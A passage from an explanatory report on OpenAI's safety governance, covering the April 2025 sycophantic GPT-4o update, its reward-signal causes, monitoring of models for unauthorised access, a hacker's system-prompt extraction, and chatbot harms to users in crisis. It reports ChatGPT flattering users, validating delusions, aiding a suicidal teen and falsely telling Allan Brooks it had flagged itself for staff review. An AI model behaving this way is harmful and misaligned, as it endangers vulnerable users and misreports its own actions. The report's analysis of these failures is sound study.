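That explanation is not entirely convincing. OpenAI also calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, yet it has published them. And almost two and a half years earlier, it had published a four-level scale for persuasion, which had serious faults but could have been a starting point.

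The missing tiers affect release decisions. OpenAI's promise not to deploy a model with an unacceptable remaining risk covers manipulation, but the company reviews each category's tiers when it decides what is acceptable. An employee who thinks a new model is dangerously manipulative can appeal to the general promise, but has no agreed test result that would show the model had crossed a threshold.

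OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may be a better way to deal with manipulation than testing models beforehand. This is reasonable for influence operations, because a propaganda campaign's success depends on how many accounts it controls, who sees its messages and whether they trust the source. Testing the model alone can't measure any of this. Investigators can watch how a group of accounts behaves, but they can find a campaign only after it has begun.

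Monitoring for influence operations is much less suited to protecting users who depend on a chatbot, because the user is the person at risk and there is no network of hostile accounts to find. A company would need to look for signs of distress or attachment in conversations. Before release, it could also test for some of the chatbot behaviour that encourages them. OpenAI built such tests for its October 2025 mental health update, but outside the framework.

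Under the regulatory document, the question can be reopened by anyone allowed to propose changes: the Safety Advisory Group, the heads of Safety Systems and Preparedness, three senior legal, compliance and security officers, and executive leadership. A researcher who wanted tiers for manipulation would probably need the support of one of them. OpenAI must also assess the document at least once every 12 months, and it has promised to draw up a corrective plan if it finds that it is not following the EU code. It made no similar promise about persuasion when it removed the category in 2025.

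### The rewrite announced in August 2026

OpenAI may revisit persuasion in the next version of the Preparedness Framework, which it promised in August 2026 after the Hugging Face breach. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the plan as a rewrite of a document that mostly dates from 2023. OpenAI more mildly promised to "evolve" the framework as part of a broader approach.

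The new version does not appear to have come out yet. On 1 September, OpenAI was still using the April 2025 version to classify Astra. The new version's categories are therefore unknown, including whether persuasion or manipulation will be among them.

OpenAI plans to extend the framework to more stages of a model's development, bringing together monitoring, security and alignment (making a model behave as intended) across training and deployment. The announced plans do not mention persuasion or manipulation.

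Deception does appear in the August plans, as one of several kinds of misbehaviour that become more dangerous when a model is good at hacking. OpenAI is training models to be more honest about their actions, abilities and limitations. That training might also make a chatbot more truthful with its users, but the company's main aim is to keep powerful models under control.

The same plans show how much authority staff can get from monitoring. When capable models use tools during reinforcement learning (training by reward) or testing, automated systems now look for activity such as unauthorised access and data theft. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers. If the systems find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless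 they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The Frontier Governance Framework recommends monitoring for manipulation, but it sets no comparable deadline and does not explicitly instruct any team to pause anything.

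## Why did no process stop the sycophantic ChatGPT update of April 2025?

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made the chatbot flatter its users and agree with them far too readily. Some staff who tried the update beforehand thought it behaved oddly, but they had no test to support their impression and could not veto the release. OpenAI went ahead because the users in its trial liked the update. The Preparedness Framework almost certainly did not cover the update, and even if it had, its tests would not have caught the problem.

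OpenAI gave its own account a week later in a post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The two accounts agree on most of what happened but differ on how clearly staff had identified the problem.

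Flattery was the most visible problem, but OpenAI acknowledged that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects examples, including ChatGPT's reply to a user who reported stopping medication and hearing radio signals through the walls: "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

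### The training change

To update ChatGPT, OpenAI tests many small changes to the training process separately and then combines them in one model. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals reflect several qualities, including whether an answer is correct, is safe, follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's rules for model behaviour) and is liked by users. The weight given to each signal shapes how the finished model behaves.

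For the April update, OpenAI added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to favor answers that agree with them. OpenAI concluded that the update's changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a frank answer scores 8 on the primary signal and 5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If user approval has weight w and the primary signal has the rest, the totals are:

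Frank answer: 8(1 − w) + 5w = 8 − 3w

Flattering answer: 6(1 − w) + 9w = 6 + 3w

The flattering answer scores higher than the frank one once w is greater than one third. If w starts at zero and two changes each add 0.2, the frank answer still scores higher when engineers test either change alone. With both changes, w is 0.4 and the flattering answer scores higher. OpenAI's early diagnosis was similar. The company had changed how the model used feedback, memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they may have made the model more sycophantic.

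It isn't clear how new this use of ratings was. OpenAI's first, shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as something the company routinely used to teach its models, but the post-mortem calls the reward based on this feedback "additional".

The system prompt, the hidden instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, may have made the sycophancy worse. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted it, and Fortune (2025) reported that his version included an instruction to "match the user's vibe". According to Georgetown Law, Aidan McLaughlin, who designs models at OpenAI, confirmed that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects.

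### What each review showed

OpenAI had several ways to catch a bad update before release.

| Review | What it looked for | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat quality, personality and general usefulness, on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on high-stakes topics such as suicide and health | High scores |
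| Frontier-risk checks | Ability to cause severe harm, for example through cyberattacks or biological weapons | None reported; OpenAI runs these only on potential frontier models |
| Red-teaming | Known harms and new risks, in frontier models and risky new products | None reported |
| A/B tests | How a small share of users respond to the new version | Users liked it |
| Hands-on testing | Whether the model feels helpful, respectful and true to the Model Spec | Some testers thought it felt "slightly off" |

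The safety evaluations could block a launch, and most of them covered risks outside the framework's tracked categories. But they mostly dealt with users who were trying to do harm, whereas a chatbot that tells someone it is brave to stop their medication puts the user at risk. OpenAI was also extending its tests for misbehaviour by the model, such as deception and hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact), but it had mostly used the results to track progress rather than to decide whether to release a model.

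The A/B tests, which compare versions of a product on different groups of users, were poorly suited to detecting sycophancy. OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-ups and then judged it partly by how many it received, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well in both training and testing.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the tests also helped OpenAI choose which version to release. Engineers had made many candidates with slightly different training recipes. The company picked the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety and gave those to some of its users. One version, which staff came to call HH, stood out. Four employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it each day.

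HH then had to pass what the company calls a "vibe check". The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

OpenAI's milder account said that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Both accounts could be accurate if the team discussed sycophancy on Slack but the formal test results recorded only general unease. In that case, the decision-makers may have received a weaker warning than the one their colleagues were discussing. If the warning reached them in full, OpenAI's post-mortem understated it.

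None of the tests that OpenAI ran before release measured sycophancy. This was surprising, because OpenAI had already written in its Model Spec that the model should not be sycophantic, and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI was also researching emotional reliance and models that mirror their users, but had not included either in its release process. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

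### The decision to launch

The update had done well in formal tests, but some experienced testers had a bad feeling about it, so OpenAI had to decide whether to withhold it. OpenAI launched the update and later called this "the wrong call". In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a software developer's commentary on the post-mortem, Willison (2025) considers OpenAI's biggest mistake to be trusting automated tests and A/B results over the people it had asked to check the model.

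The public accounts do not identify who made the decision. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, but that does not show that he overruled Model Behavior. In July 2025, Georgetown Law's open questions included how the update was approved and who was accountable for the approval. The New York Times investigation that November did not settle either question.

After release, OpenAI acted much faster. Users immediately complained that ChatGPT was praising them excessively, and by Sunday 27 April the company had decided to withdraw HH. It changed the system prompt late that night and on Monday began a full rollback that took about 24 hours. An internal investigation found that training had given too much weight to conversations that users liked.

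### Why the framework did not apply

OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework ten days before it finished releasing the update. The framework covers any new or updated release that could plausibly reach one of its capability thresholds, unless an existing Safeguards Report addresses the risk. A friendlier GPT-4o was no more likely than the previous version to reach the thresholds for weapons, hacking or AI self-improvement.

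The update does not fit any of the kinds of release that OpenAI's framework covers. GPT-4o was almost a year old, and the framework's examples of frontier models are the newer o1 and o3. The framework also covers significant changes in how OpenAI offers an existing model, but only if the model's existing reports no longer reasonably apply. Better memory does not seem to meet that condition, because remembering a user's earlier conversations would not obviously make GPT-4o better at designing weapons.

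The rule for incremental updates is the closest match, but it applies only if there is an unexpected jump in capability. The update changed the model's personality, but engineers also wanted it to improve the model's science and coding, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that it had improved the model's intelligence. However, neither OpenAI nor the New York Times reported an unexpected jump.

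A footnote makes the exclusion clearer. If OpenAI has found a model to be below the High threshold, its fine-tuned versions ordinarily need no further safety measures unless there is reason to think capability has risen significantly.

An employee could in principle have asked the Safety Advisory Group to treat HH as an ambiguous case, but would have had to argue that the update might make the model much more capable in a dangerous area. Evidence that the model praised bad business ideas would have been irrelevant to that argument.

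Even if the group had agreed to cover HH, OpenAI would have tested it only for the three tracked dangers and very probably passed it. To catch the sycophancy, the company would have needed to cover changes in behaviour, add a category that included it, and measure propensity as well as capability.

OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework at around the same time, but keeping it probably would not have stopped HH, because the old category measured a model's power to change minds and HH's responses mostly affirmed what users already believed.

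### The promise to block launches

OpenAI admitted that its review of behaviour had been "less robust and formalized" than its review of tracked risks. It promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to stop a launch, based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B tests looked good.

If this rule had applied in April, Model Behavior's objection would have been enough reason to hold HH back. But the promise didn't give the team a veto. Someone still had to weigh the objection against the other evidence, and the company didn't say who would do that or how bad a result had to be to block a release. It made the promise in a blog post, without a written decision procedure like the one that supports the Preparedness Framework.

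OpenAI also made smaller commitments to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give hands-on testing more weight, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and explain the known limitations of even minor updates.

#### The rollback to another sycophantic version

OpenAI replaced HH by going back to GG, which it had released in late March. But according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GG was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had said on X made ChatGPT too sycophantic. The company did not want to go back further because it would have lost GG's improvements in maths, science and coding.

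In its post-mortem, OpenAI described the restored version as having "more balanced responses". It was presumably more balanced than the withdrawn update, but OpenAI did not tell users there that its chief executive had criticised the restored version too. OpenAI also adjusted the system prompt of the model that remained in use. It later wrote in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that changes to a system prompt have a more limited effect than changes to training.

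Restoring GG did not strictly break the promise, which concerned future launches. OpenAI needed a replacement quickly, and GG was better than HH. Still, the company knowingly accepted a fault in GG's behaviour to keep capability gains, in the same week that it promised to treat such faults as reasons to stop a release.

#### Later models

By August 2025, OpenAI had a test for sycophancy and was publishing the results. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 chat model 0.052, and the version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering 0.040, where a lower score means less sycophancy. In early trials with real users, the main GPT-5 model was sycophantic 69% less often than GPT-4o with free users and 75% less often with paying users.

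These results show that OpenAI worked on the problem. They are weaker evidence that it had a rule that could block a release, because its discussion of them in the system card gives no score that GPT-5 had to reach. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the same kind of grader produced both the reward and the test results, GPT-5 may have learned partly to get high scores from the grader, and both the training and the tests could have missed some milder or subtler flattery.

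OpenAI released GPT-5 in August before it had finished its tests for emotional reliance. When it later ran those tests, which use deliberately hard cases, on the 15 August version of the model, only 51% of answers complied with its policies. The version released on 3 October scored 98%. OpenAI therefore had no result on emotional reliance that could have delayed the August release under its new rule.

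In August 2026, OpenAI released a model despite a bad result on a test of this kind. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for new default models in ChatGPT, reports tests in which simulated users hold long, difficult conversations with a model. In the self-harm test, the share of messages that broke the company's policies rose from 3.3% for the previous model to 9.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI considered the rise statistically significant but released the model because it had seen no increase in undesirable responses in online trials. It promised to keep monitoring and to investigate why the results differed.

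As in April 2025, good results from real users outweighed a warning from another kind of test. The evidence from users was better this time, because OpenAI was looking for undesirable answers and not just measuring whether people liked the model. But conversations about self-harm are rare, so a trial could miss a real increase in undesirable answers unless it included very many users. The decision may have been right, but it suggests that a significant decline in a behaviour test does not automatically block a release.

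The card also shows progress on openness. OpenAI had not actively announced the April 2025 update because it expected the changes to be subtle. In 2026 it published declines in the results for self-harm, gore and sexual content, and described an extra safeguard against sexual material. But the card has no separate section on sycophancy, so the public cannot compare models on the sycophancy measure that OpenAI introduced after the April 2025 update.

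OpenAI has gone furthest in making behaviour tests binding where the danger is closer to the categories it tracks. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI introduced blocking alignment tests for Astra, and an initial period of restricted internal use, because the model was skilled at hacking and could act on its own.

System cards describe models that OpenAI decided to release, so they can't show whether it has kept its promise. If Model Behavior's successors have since blocked a flattering version, the public may never have heard of it. Outsiders can verify that OpenAI now measures much more of its models' behaviour, but they have much less evidence about what the company does when the results are bad.

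### Growth as a rival explanation

Another explanation is that the framework's scope hardly mattered, because OpenAI wanted more people to use ChatGPT and HH made users more likely to return. There is good evidence for this. By April 2025, the rate at which users returned each day or week had become an important measure for the team that ran ChatGPT. User approval was a reward in the update's training and later a reason to launch it.

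The company's behaviour after the promise also supports this reading. In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that the safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Around the start of December, Altman told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", as Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) report in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*. Those signals include the one-click feedback that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. The company believed it had dealt with the worst effects, and its internal figures showed the approach greatly increased use.

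OpenAI denies that it pursues engagement for its own sake. Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said that the company looks at whether people return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful to them. OpenAI has also been willing to disappoint some loyal users. In January 2026 it announced that it would retire GPT-4o the following month, although Fortune (2026) estimated that about 100,000 people still used the model every day and some were deeply attached to it. They made up only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users, so OpenAI gave up fairly little by retiring the model.

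The pursuit of growth does not fully explain the failure. OpenAI kept GG for its maths, science and coding, which is a different motive from keeping people talking. A company with no interest in growth might also have released HH, because every formal test looked good and the only objection was based on an impression. A sycophancy test could have given the Model Behavior team a number to weigh against the return rate.

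Georgetown Law raises another possibility, that OpenAI had weakened its safety work before the update. It cites a 10 April Financial Times report that the company had substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing. The cuts may have mattered for other risks, but more time on the same tests would not have revealed a fault that none of them measured.

The framework's narrow scope was at most an indirect cause of the missing sycophancy test. OpenAI could have built one outside the framework, as it did within months, and it already let other safety evaluations outside the tracked categories block a launch. The company's admission that its review of behaviour was weaker suggests that its most rigorous procedures had developed around the risks it tracked. But the immediate reason for the launch was that OpenAI trusted its user data more than its testers. Adding sycophancy to the framework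 would have forced the company to measure it and report the result to the Safety Advisory Group, though the chief executive could still have approved the release.

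## Who was responsible for companion chatbots and users in distress?

ChatGPT's problems with vulnerable users continued after OpenAI withdrew the April 2025 update, and some had started before it. OpenAI staff had worried about emotional dependence on chatbots since 2020. Yet in the spring of 2025 the company still wasn't searching conversations for signs of distress, and the public accounts don't identify any team whose job was to protect the users in those conversations. OpenAI has since built clinical tests, parental alerts and a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, but in October 2026 outside testers reported serious gaps in the teen version.

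### Replika and the ban on adult content

Before ChatGPT, outside developers could build products on OpenAI's language model. One such product was Replika, an app for creating AI friends. Many users fell in love with theirs. Steven Adler, who was still at OpenAI at the time, recalled to Hill and Valentino-DeVries that when Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on forums that they needed their companions to cope with depression, anxiety and suicidal feelings.

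Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested how the company's model handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. It sometimes replied with disturbing, detailed guidance. Staff argued in memos and on Slack about companionship and emotional manipulation. Krueger and some colleagues thought it was risky to let Replika use the technology, while others thought adults should be allowed to do what they wanted.

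OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its tools for "adult content". Replika was one reason to want such a rule, and a customer's role-playing game was another. That spring Adler, who was then leading the product safety team, discovered that the game was producing sexual fantasies, some involving children or violent abductions. Players started some of these stories and the AI started others, according to his essay in DT Next's *Moral hazard*.

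OpenAI listened to the staff who raised a concern in 2020 and changed its policy. But the new rule covered sex, and Krueger was also worried about dependence. A companion that never mentions sex can still become someone's only confidant. The rule also worked by restricting outside developers, and once OpenAI had a popular chatbot of its own, there was no outside developer to restrict. Anyone who objected to emotional dependence was then objecting to a feature of the company's main product. Krueger later said that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

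### What investigators were looking for

In March 2025, Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other company leaders began to receive puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman forwarded the emails to a few deputies and asked them to investigate. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said this was how the new behaviour got "on our radar".

OpenAI's investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and, as the law requires, material that exploits children. They did not look for self-harm or psychological distress, so OpenAI could not tell how common the disturbing conversations were.

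Investigators' job was to catch people who break rules, which explains this gap better than the Preparedness Framework does. Someone who tells a chatbot about a delusion has broken no rules, and closing their account would be unlikely to help them. The framework didn't track user distress, but it didn't track fraud or child exploitation either, and investigators had a mandate to find those.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These are the cases two journalists could find, so they can't be used to estimate how common such crises are, but they were enough to show that the emails to Altman were not isolated.

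By June 2025, OpenAI's safety systems team had some responsibility for the problem. Its head, Johannes Heidecke, gave an internal presentation on the team's efforts to make ChatGPT safe for vulnerable users. Employees approached him afterwards to offer help, and some described what friends or relatives had been through. Staff evidently cared about the issue, but the company had lacked a way to get information about it to people who could act.

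### The Brooks conversations

Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, spent about three weeks in 2025 convinced that he had discovered a mathematical formula on which the fate of the world depended. ChatGPT encouraged him through more than a million words and 300 hours of conversation. Another chatbot, Google's Gemini, helped him stop believing it. Adler, who had left OpenAI by then, studied the whole exchange, and *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) describes his findings.

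OpenAI had classifiers, programs that automatically label text, which could detect that ChatGPT was validating Brooks far too much. But in Adler's words, "the signal was disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". This could mean that the company never ran the classifiers on live conversations like this one, or that it ran them but assigned nobody to read the results. In either case, OpenAI had a way to measure the behaviour but had not made anyone responsible for using it.

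Brooks himself also wrote repeatedly to the company's support staff, describing the psychological harm and including excerpts from the conversation. They sent mostly generic or irrelevant replies, such as advice on personalisation settings, and did not pass his case to the Trust & Safety team. This is harder to excuse than the unused classifiers, because staff don't need a monitoring system to notice a customer's own report of a breakdown.

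ChatGPT told Brooks that it had reported itself by submitting "multiple critical flags" and that staff would review the conversation as a serious incident. None of this was true, and ChatGPT had no ability to make such a report. The claims were so convincing that Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, contacted the company to check. A user who believes help is coming may well stop looking for it elsewhere.

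OpenAI responded that Brooks had used an earlier version and that it had since improved how ChatGPT treats people in distress. Adler recommended that AI companies staff their support teams properly, use the safety tools they already have, and nudge people in very long sessions to start new ones. A company could do all of this without changing its safety framework. Under the incident plan that OpenAI described in May 2026, a complaint like Brooks's can trigger an assessment, but only if a support worker recognises what the complaint is about.

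### The Raine and Character.AI lawsuits

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, signed up for ChatGPT in 2024 for help with schoolwork. In March 2025 he began talking to it about suicide, and he died on 11 April. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT periodically suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from confiding in his family, and that its final messages included practical help with the method.

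Raine died two weeks before OpenAI released the sycophantic April update and four days before it published the version of its framework that dropped persuasion, so neither change played a part in his death. OpenAI's framework still had a persuasion category throughout his conversations about suicide, and that category did not protect him.

His parents sued in August 2025. Their *First Amended Complaint* names three OpenAI companies, Altman, and up to ten unidentified employees and ten unidentified investors. They claim that ChatGPT had a defective design and that OpenAI failed to warn users, and they bring each claim under both negligence and strict liability. Under strict liability, they would not have to prove that anyone was careless, which suits a case in which outsiders can't tell who inside the company was responsible for what.

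In an amended complaint filed that October, the family's lawyers changed their accusation against OpenAI from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which requires them to prove that the company knew about the risks and disregarded them. The family says OpenAI revised the Model Spec two months before Raine's death and removed suicide and self-harm from one of its lists, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Relaxed Self-Harm Safeguards Before Suicide, Suit Says* (2025) reports. According to TIME (2025), the family argues that the earlier safeguards would have kept ChatGPT out of conversations about those subjects.

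Krueger's tests in 2020 are some evidence that people at OpenAI knew a language model could give dangerous answers about suicide. They don't show what the people who edited the Model Spec knew in 2025. If the family is right about the edit, the Preparedness Framework could hardly have covered it, because the edit changed the model's rules, not its capabilities.

OpenAI denies liability, citing misuse of ChatGPT and limits on the company's liability, according to Malik in *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*. After the family first sued, the company acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. That admission concerns the product in general and doesn't establish whether the fault caused this death.

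Character.AI, which runs a chatbot platform popular with teenagers, has faced similar accusations. In October 2025 it was fighting a lawsuit over the death of a 14-year-old boy. The suit alleges that a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character formed a sexually abusive relationship with the boy and pushed him to kill himself, as Fortune (2025) reported. The company later banned teenagers from its platform, Built In notes. A ban is much cruder than a test of model behaviour and works only if the company can tell who is a teenager, but it spares the company from deciding how much attachment is too much.

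### When to alert someone outside the company

Once a company starts looking for people in danger, it has to decide when to tell someone else. A woman has sued OpenAI in a Florida federal court over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

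When someone has died, the argument for a low threshold for reporting users to police is obvious. But more than a billion people now use ChatGPT each week. If a detector wrongly flagged one in a million of them each week and OpenAI reported every case, police would receive more than 1,000 mistaken reports a week. People who feared being reported might also stop confiding in a chatbot and not turn to anyone else.

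Calling the police is not always safe either. Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old with bipolar and schizoaffective disorders, came to believe that OpenAI had killed a conscious being inside its software. On 25 April 2025, he told ChatGPT that he planned to provoke police officers into shooting him. Its first replies appeared to encourage him, but then its safety filters activated and it urged him to get help. The same day, his father called the police after an altercation, hoping they would take him for a psychiatric evaluation. Taylor reportedly charged at the officers with a knife, and they shot him dead. In a case like this, a faster alert might have helped if it had gone to a crisis team rather than the police.

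Parents are a more natural first contact for a minor, and a false alarm does less harm if it leads only to an awkward conversation at home. *Friend or Tool?* (2025), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes the new procedures OpenAI announced in September 2025 for escalating conversations about self-harm, and the controls that let parents limit what ChatGPT discusses with their children. Someone still has to set the threshold for an alert, and the dispute over ChatGPT for Teens is partly about where OpenAI has set it.

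### What the studies show about cause

OpenAI first studied how ChatGPT affected its users' emotional well-being because of the chatbot's voice mode. In May 2024 the company demonstrated the mode, which sighed, paused for breath and became so flirtatious during a livestream that staff cut the sound. Outside testers who tried it thanked the chatbot more often than usual, and some told it "I'll miss you" when testing ended.

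In the autumn of 2024, OpenAI's safety researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and recruited 981 people to use the chatbot every day for a month. They were surprised to find that the chatbot's voice made no difference. On average, the people who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes. They also had more emotional conversations, which sometimes included pet names for the chatbot or discussions of whether it was conscious.

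Heavy use of ChatGPT may make people lonely, lonely people may talk to it more, or something else, such as losing a job, may make people both lonelier and freer to chat. The link between heavy use and loneliness doesn't separate these explanations, because people differ in how much they want to use a chatbot in the first place. To separate them, researchers would have to assign some people to much heavier use than others and see who fared worse.

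The study was also too small to say anything about crises like Brooks's. At OpenAI's later estimate of 0.07% of users with possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, the expected number among the participants is

981 × 0.0007 ≈ 0.7

or less than one person. A month-long study of this size can detect a modest change in average loneliness. It could easily miss a rare disaster, even one that affected hundreds of thousands of people across all of ChatGPT's users.

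Some psychiatric researchers doubt that a chatbot can cause psychosis on its own. The scientists Columbia Magazine interviewed suspect that the reported breakdowns involved people who were already close to serious mental illness. Brooks, who had no such history, doesn't fit this pattern well, but one case isn't enough to settle the question.

Even if the researchers are right, it matters whether a chatbot can trigger a crisis in someone. They suspect that it could, because it feels like a person and people tend to trust someone they know. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that 5% to 15% of the population may be prone to delusional thinking, which is why some of them thought OpenAI was understating the risk when Altman spoke of "a very small percentage of users".

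Researchers have established little about the mental health harms of chatbots. For an August 2026 review in *npj Digital Medicine*, Alexander Diel, John Torous, Pim Cuijpers and colleagues started with 3,137 papers and found 119 on the mental health harms of chatbots based on language models. They catalogued 22 types of harm, but concluded that the frequency of sycophancy, bias and false statements, and their effect on users, remain unclear, according to SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026). Chatbots may also prevent some deaths. Among Replika users who took part in research in late 2021, 3% volunteered that the chatbot had stopped them from attempting suicide. This is only what the users believed, but the lawsuits rest partly on equally uncertain judgements about what would have happened otherwise.

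Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute found in July 2025 that training language models to be warmer made them less reliable. Because the researchers changed the training themselves, the experiment is good evidence that training for warmth reduces accuracy. It isn't evidence about how a warm, unreliable chatbot affects the people who talk to it.

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues) tested ten models on 48,540 simulated conversations. The models showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7% of evaluations but avoided the undesirable ones in only 53.1%. The best and worst models were 38.6 percentage points apart on avoiding harmful behaviour, compared with 15.9 points on being helpful. An AI did the scoring, and it agreed with the majority of human experts in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. The same limit applies to this study,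 since no real users took part and the results can't show that anyone was better or worse off. Still, the wide gap between models on avoiding harmful behaviour suggests that developers have a good deal of control over it.

### What OpenAI built afterwards

GPT-5 flattered users less than GPT-4o and pushed back against delusional thinking. OpenAI also began suggesting breaks during long sessions and searching conversations for discussion of suicide and self-harm.

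For the October 2025 update, clinicians helped write detailed guides that OpenAI calls taxonomies. These describe the features of a sensitive conversation and what a good or bad answer looks like, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI strengthens ChatGPT mental health guardrails*. They gave testers a written standard for scoring a model, which the Model Behavior team had lacked in April.

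OpenAI reported 65% to 80% fewer bad answers as a result. In a post quoted by Santa Clara University, Adler had already warned that companies are more inclined to publish results that make them look good. But psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, also judged GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems and at giving advice suited to a particular condition. It still failed to notice harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. The MIT laboratory that had worked with OpenAI found a significant improvement too, except when users said they felt addicted to chatbots. OpenAI had therefore made more progress on recognising a crisis than on the dependence that had worried its staff in 2020.

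Transluce, an independent research group, published a much larger test in August 2026. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between people in crisis and 77 versions of models from several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Newer models responded far better than older ones when the crisis was obvious, but they still sometimes struggled when the signs were less clear, such as when a user asked for a story or a role-play about suicide. OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised information about how real people use their chatbots for mental health support, which made the simulations more realistic than most outsiders could manage.

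In September 2026 OpenAI released a mental health benchmark developed with help from more than 80 licensed mental health experts. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) explains that most earlier tests focused on emergencies. The new benchmark also covers ordinary conversations, such as those about a difficult relationship or everyday stress. This is a sensible extension, because people are more likely to become dependent on a chatbot through many ordinary conversations than through one emergency. The benchmark is also open, so other people can check OpenAI's results.

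#### Adult mode

Some customers also objected to the results of OpenAI's safety work. Users complained that GPT-5 was cold, and within 24 hours the company partly restored the previous model. In October 2025 Altman announced that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would soon let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT, ending the ban that dated from the Replika dispute. OpenAI planned to ask a new council of outside experts how erotica might affect users' well-being, but announced the feature before getting their answer.

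Ryan Beiermeister, who led product policy and helped write the rules for ChatGPT's behaviour, raised concerns about the plan. OpenAI dismissed her soon afterwards. According to TechRadar, the company says her departure had nothing to do with her objections and followed an allegation of discrimination, which she calls "absolutely false". Outsiders can't tell which account is right. Even if OpenAI's is, there is no sign that her concerns led to a formal decision by anyone who could stop the feature.

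By the end of March 2026 OpenAI had backed away from erotica anyway. Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) gives some likely reasons. A scandal over sexual images at xAI had alarmed investors, and OpenAI's system for predicting users' ages was wrong more than 10% of the time, so children might have gained access. Objectors could cite that error rate, which also matters well beyond erotica because OpenAI uses the same kind of prediction to decide which users get its protections for teenagers.

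### The dispute over ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026, less than two weeks after it described a partnership with the American Psychological Association in *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026). The product consists of settings, instructions and classifiers that OpenAI switches on for accounts it knows or suspects belong to people aged 13 to 17. For these users, the Model Spec forbids ChatGPT to use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings.

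Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute had already tested ChatGPT with teenage accounts in July and early August. After the launch, it ran the same prompts again, more than 4,000 in all. In October, its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. OpenAI rejected the findings, and *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) set out the company's replies.

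| Protection | What the institute found | OpenAI's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts to parents | No alerts from more than a dozen new accounts, even after explicit talk of suicide, self-harm or disordered eating | Many of the tests took place before the parent's and teenager's accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours |
| Referrals to crisis services | ChatGPT missed more than one in four that testers thought necessary | Its own larger-scale data show that it displayed hotline details to under-18s more often |
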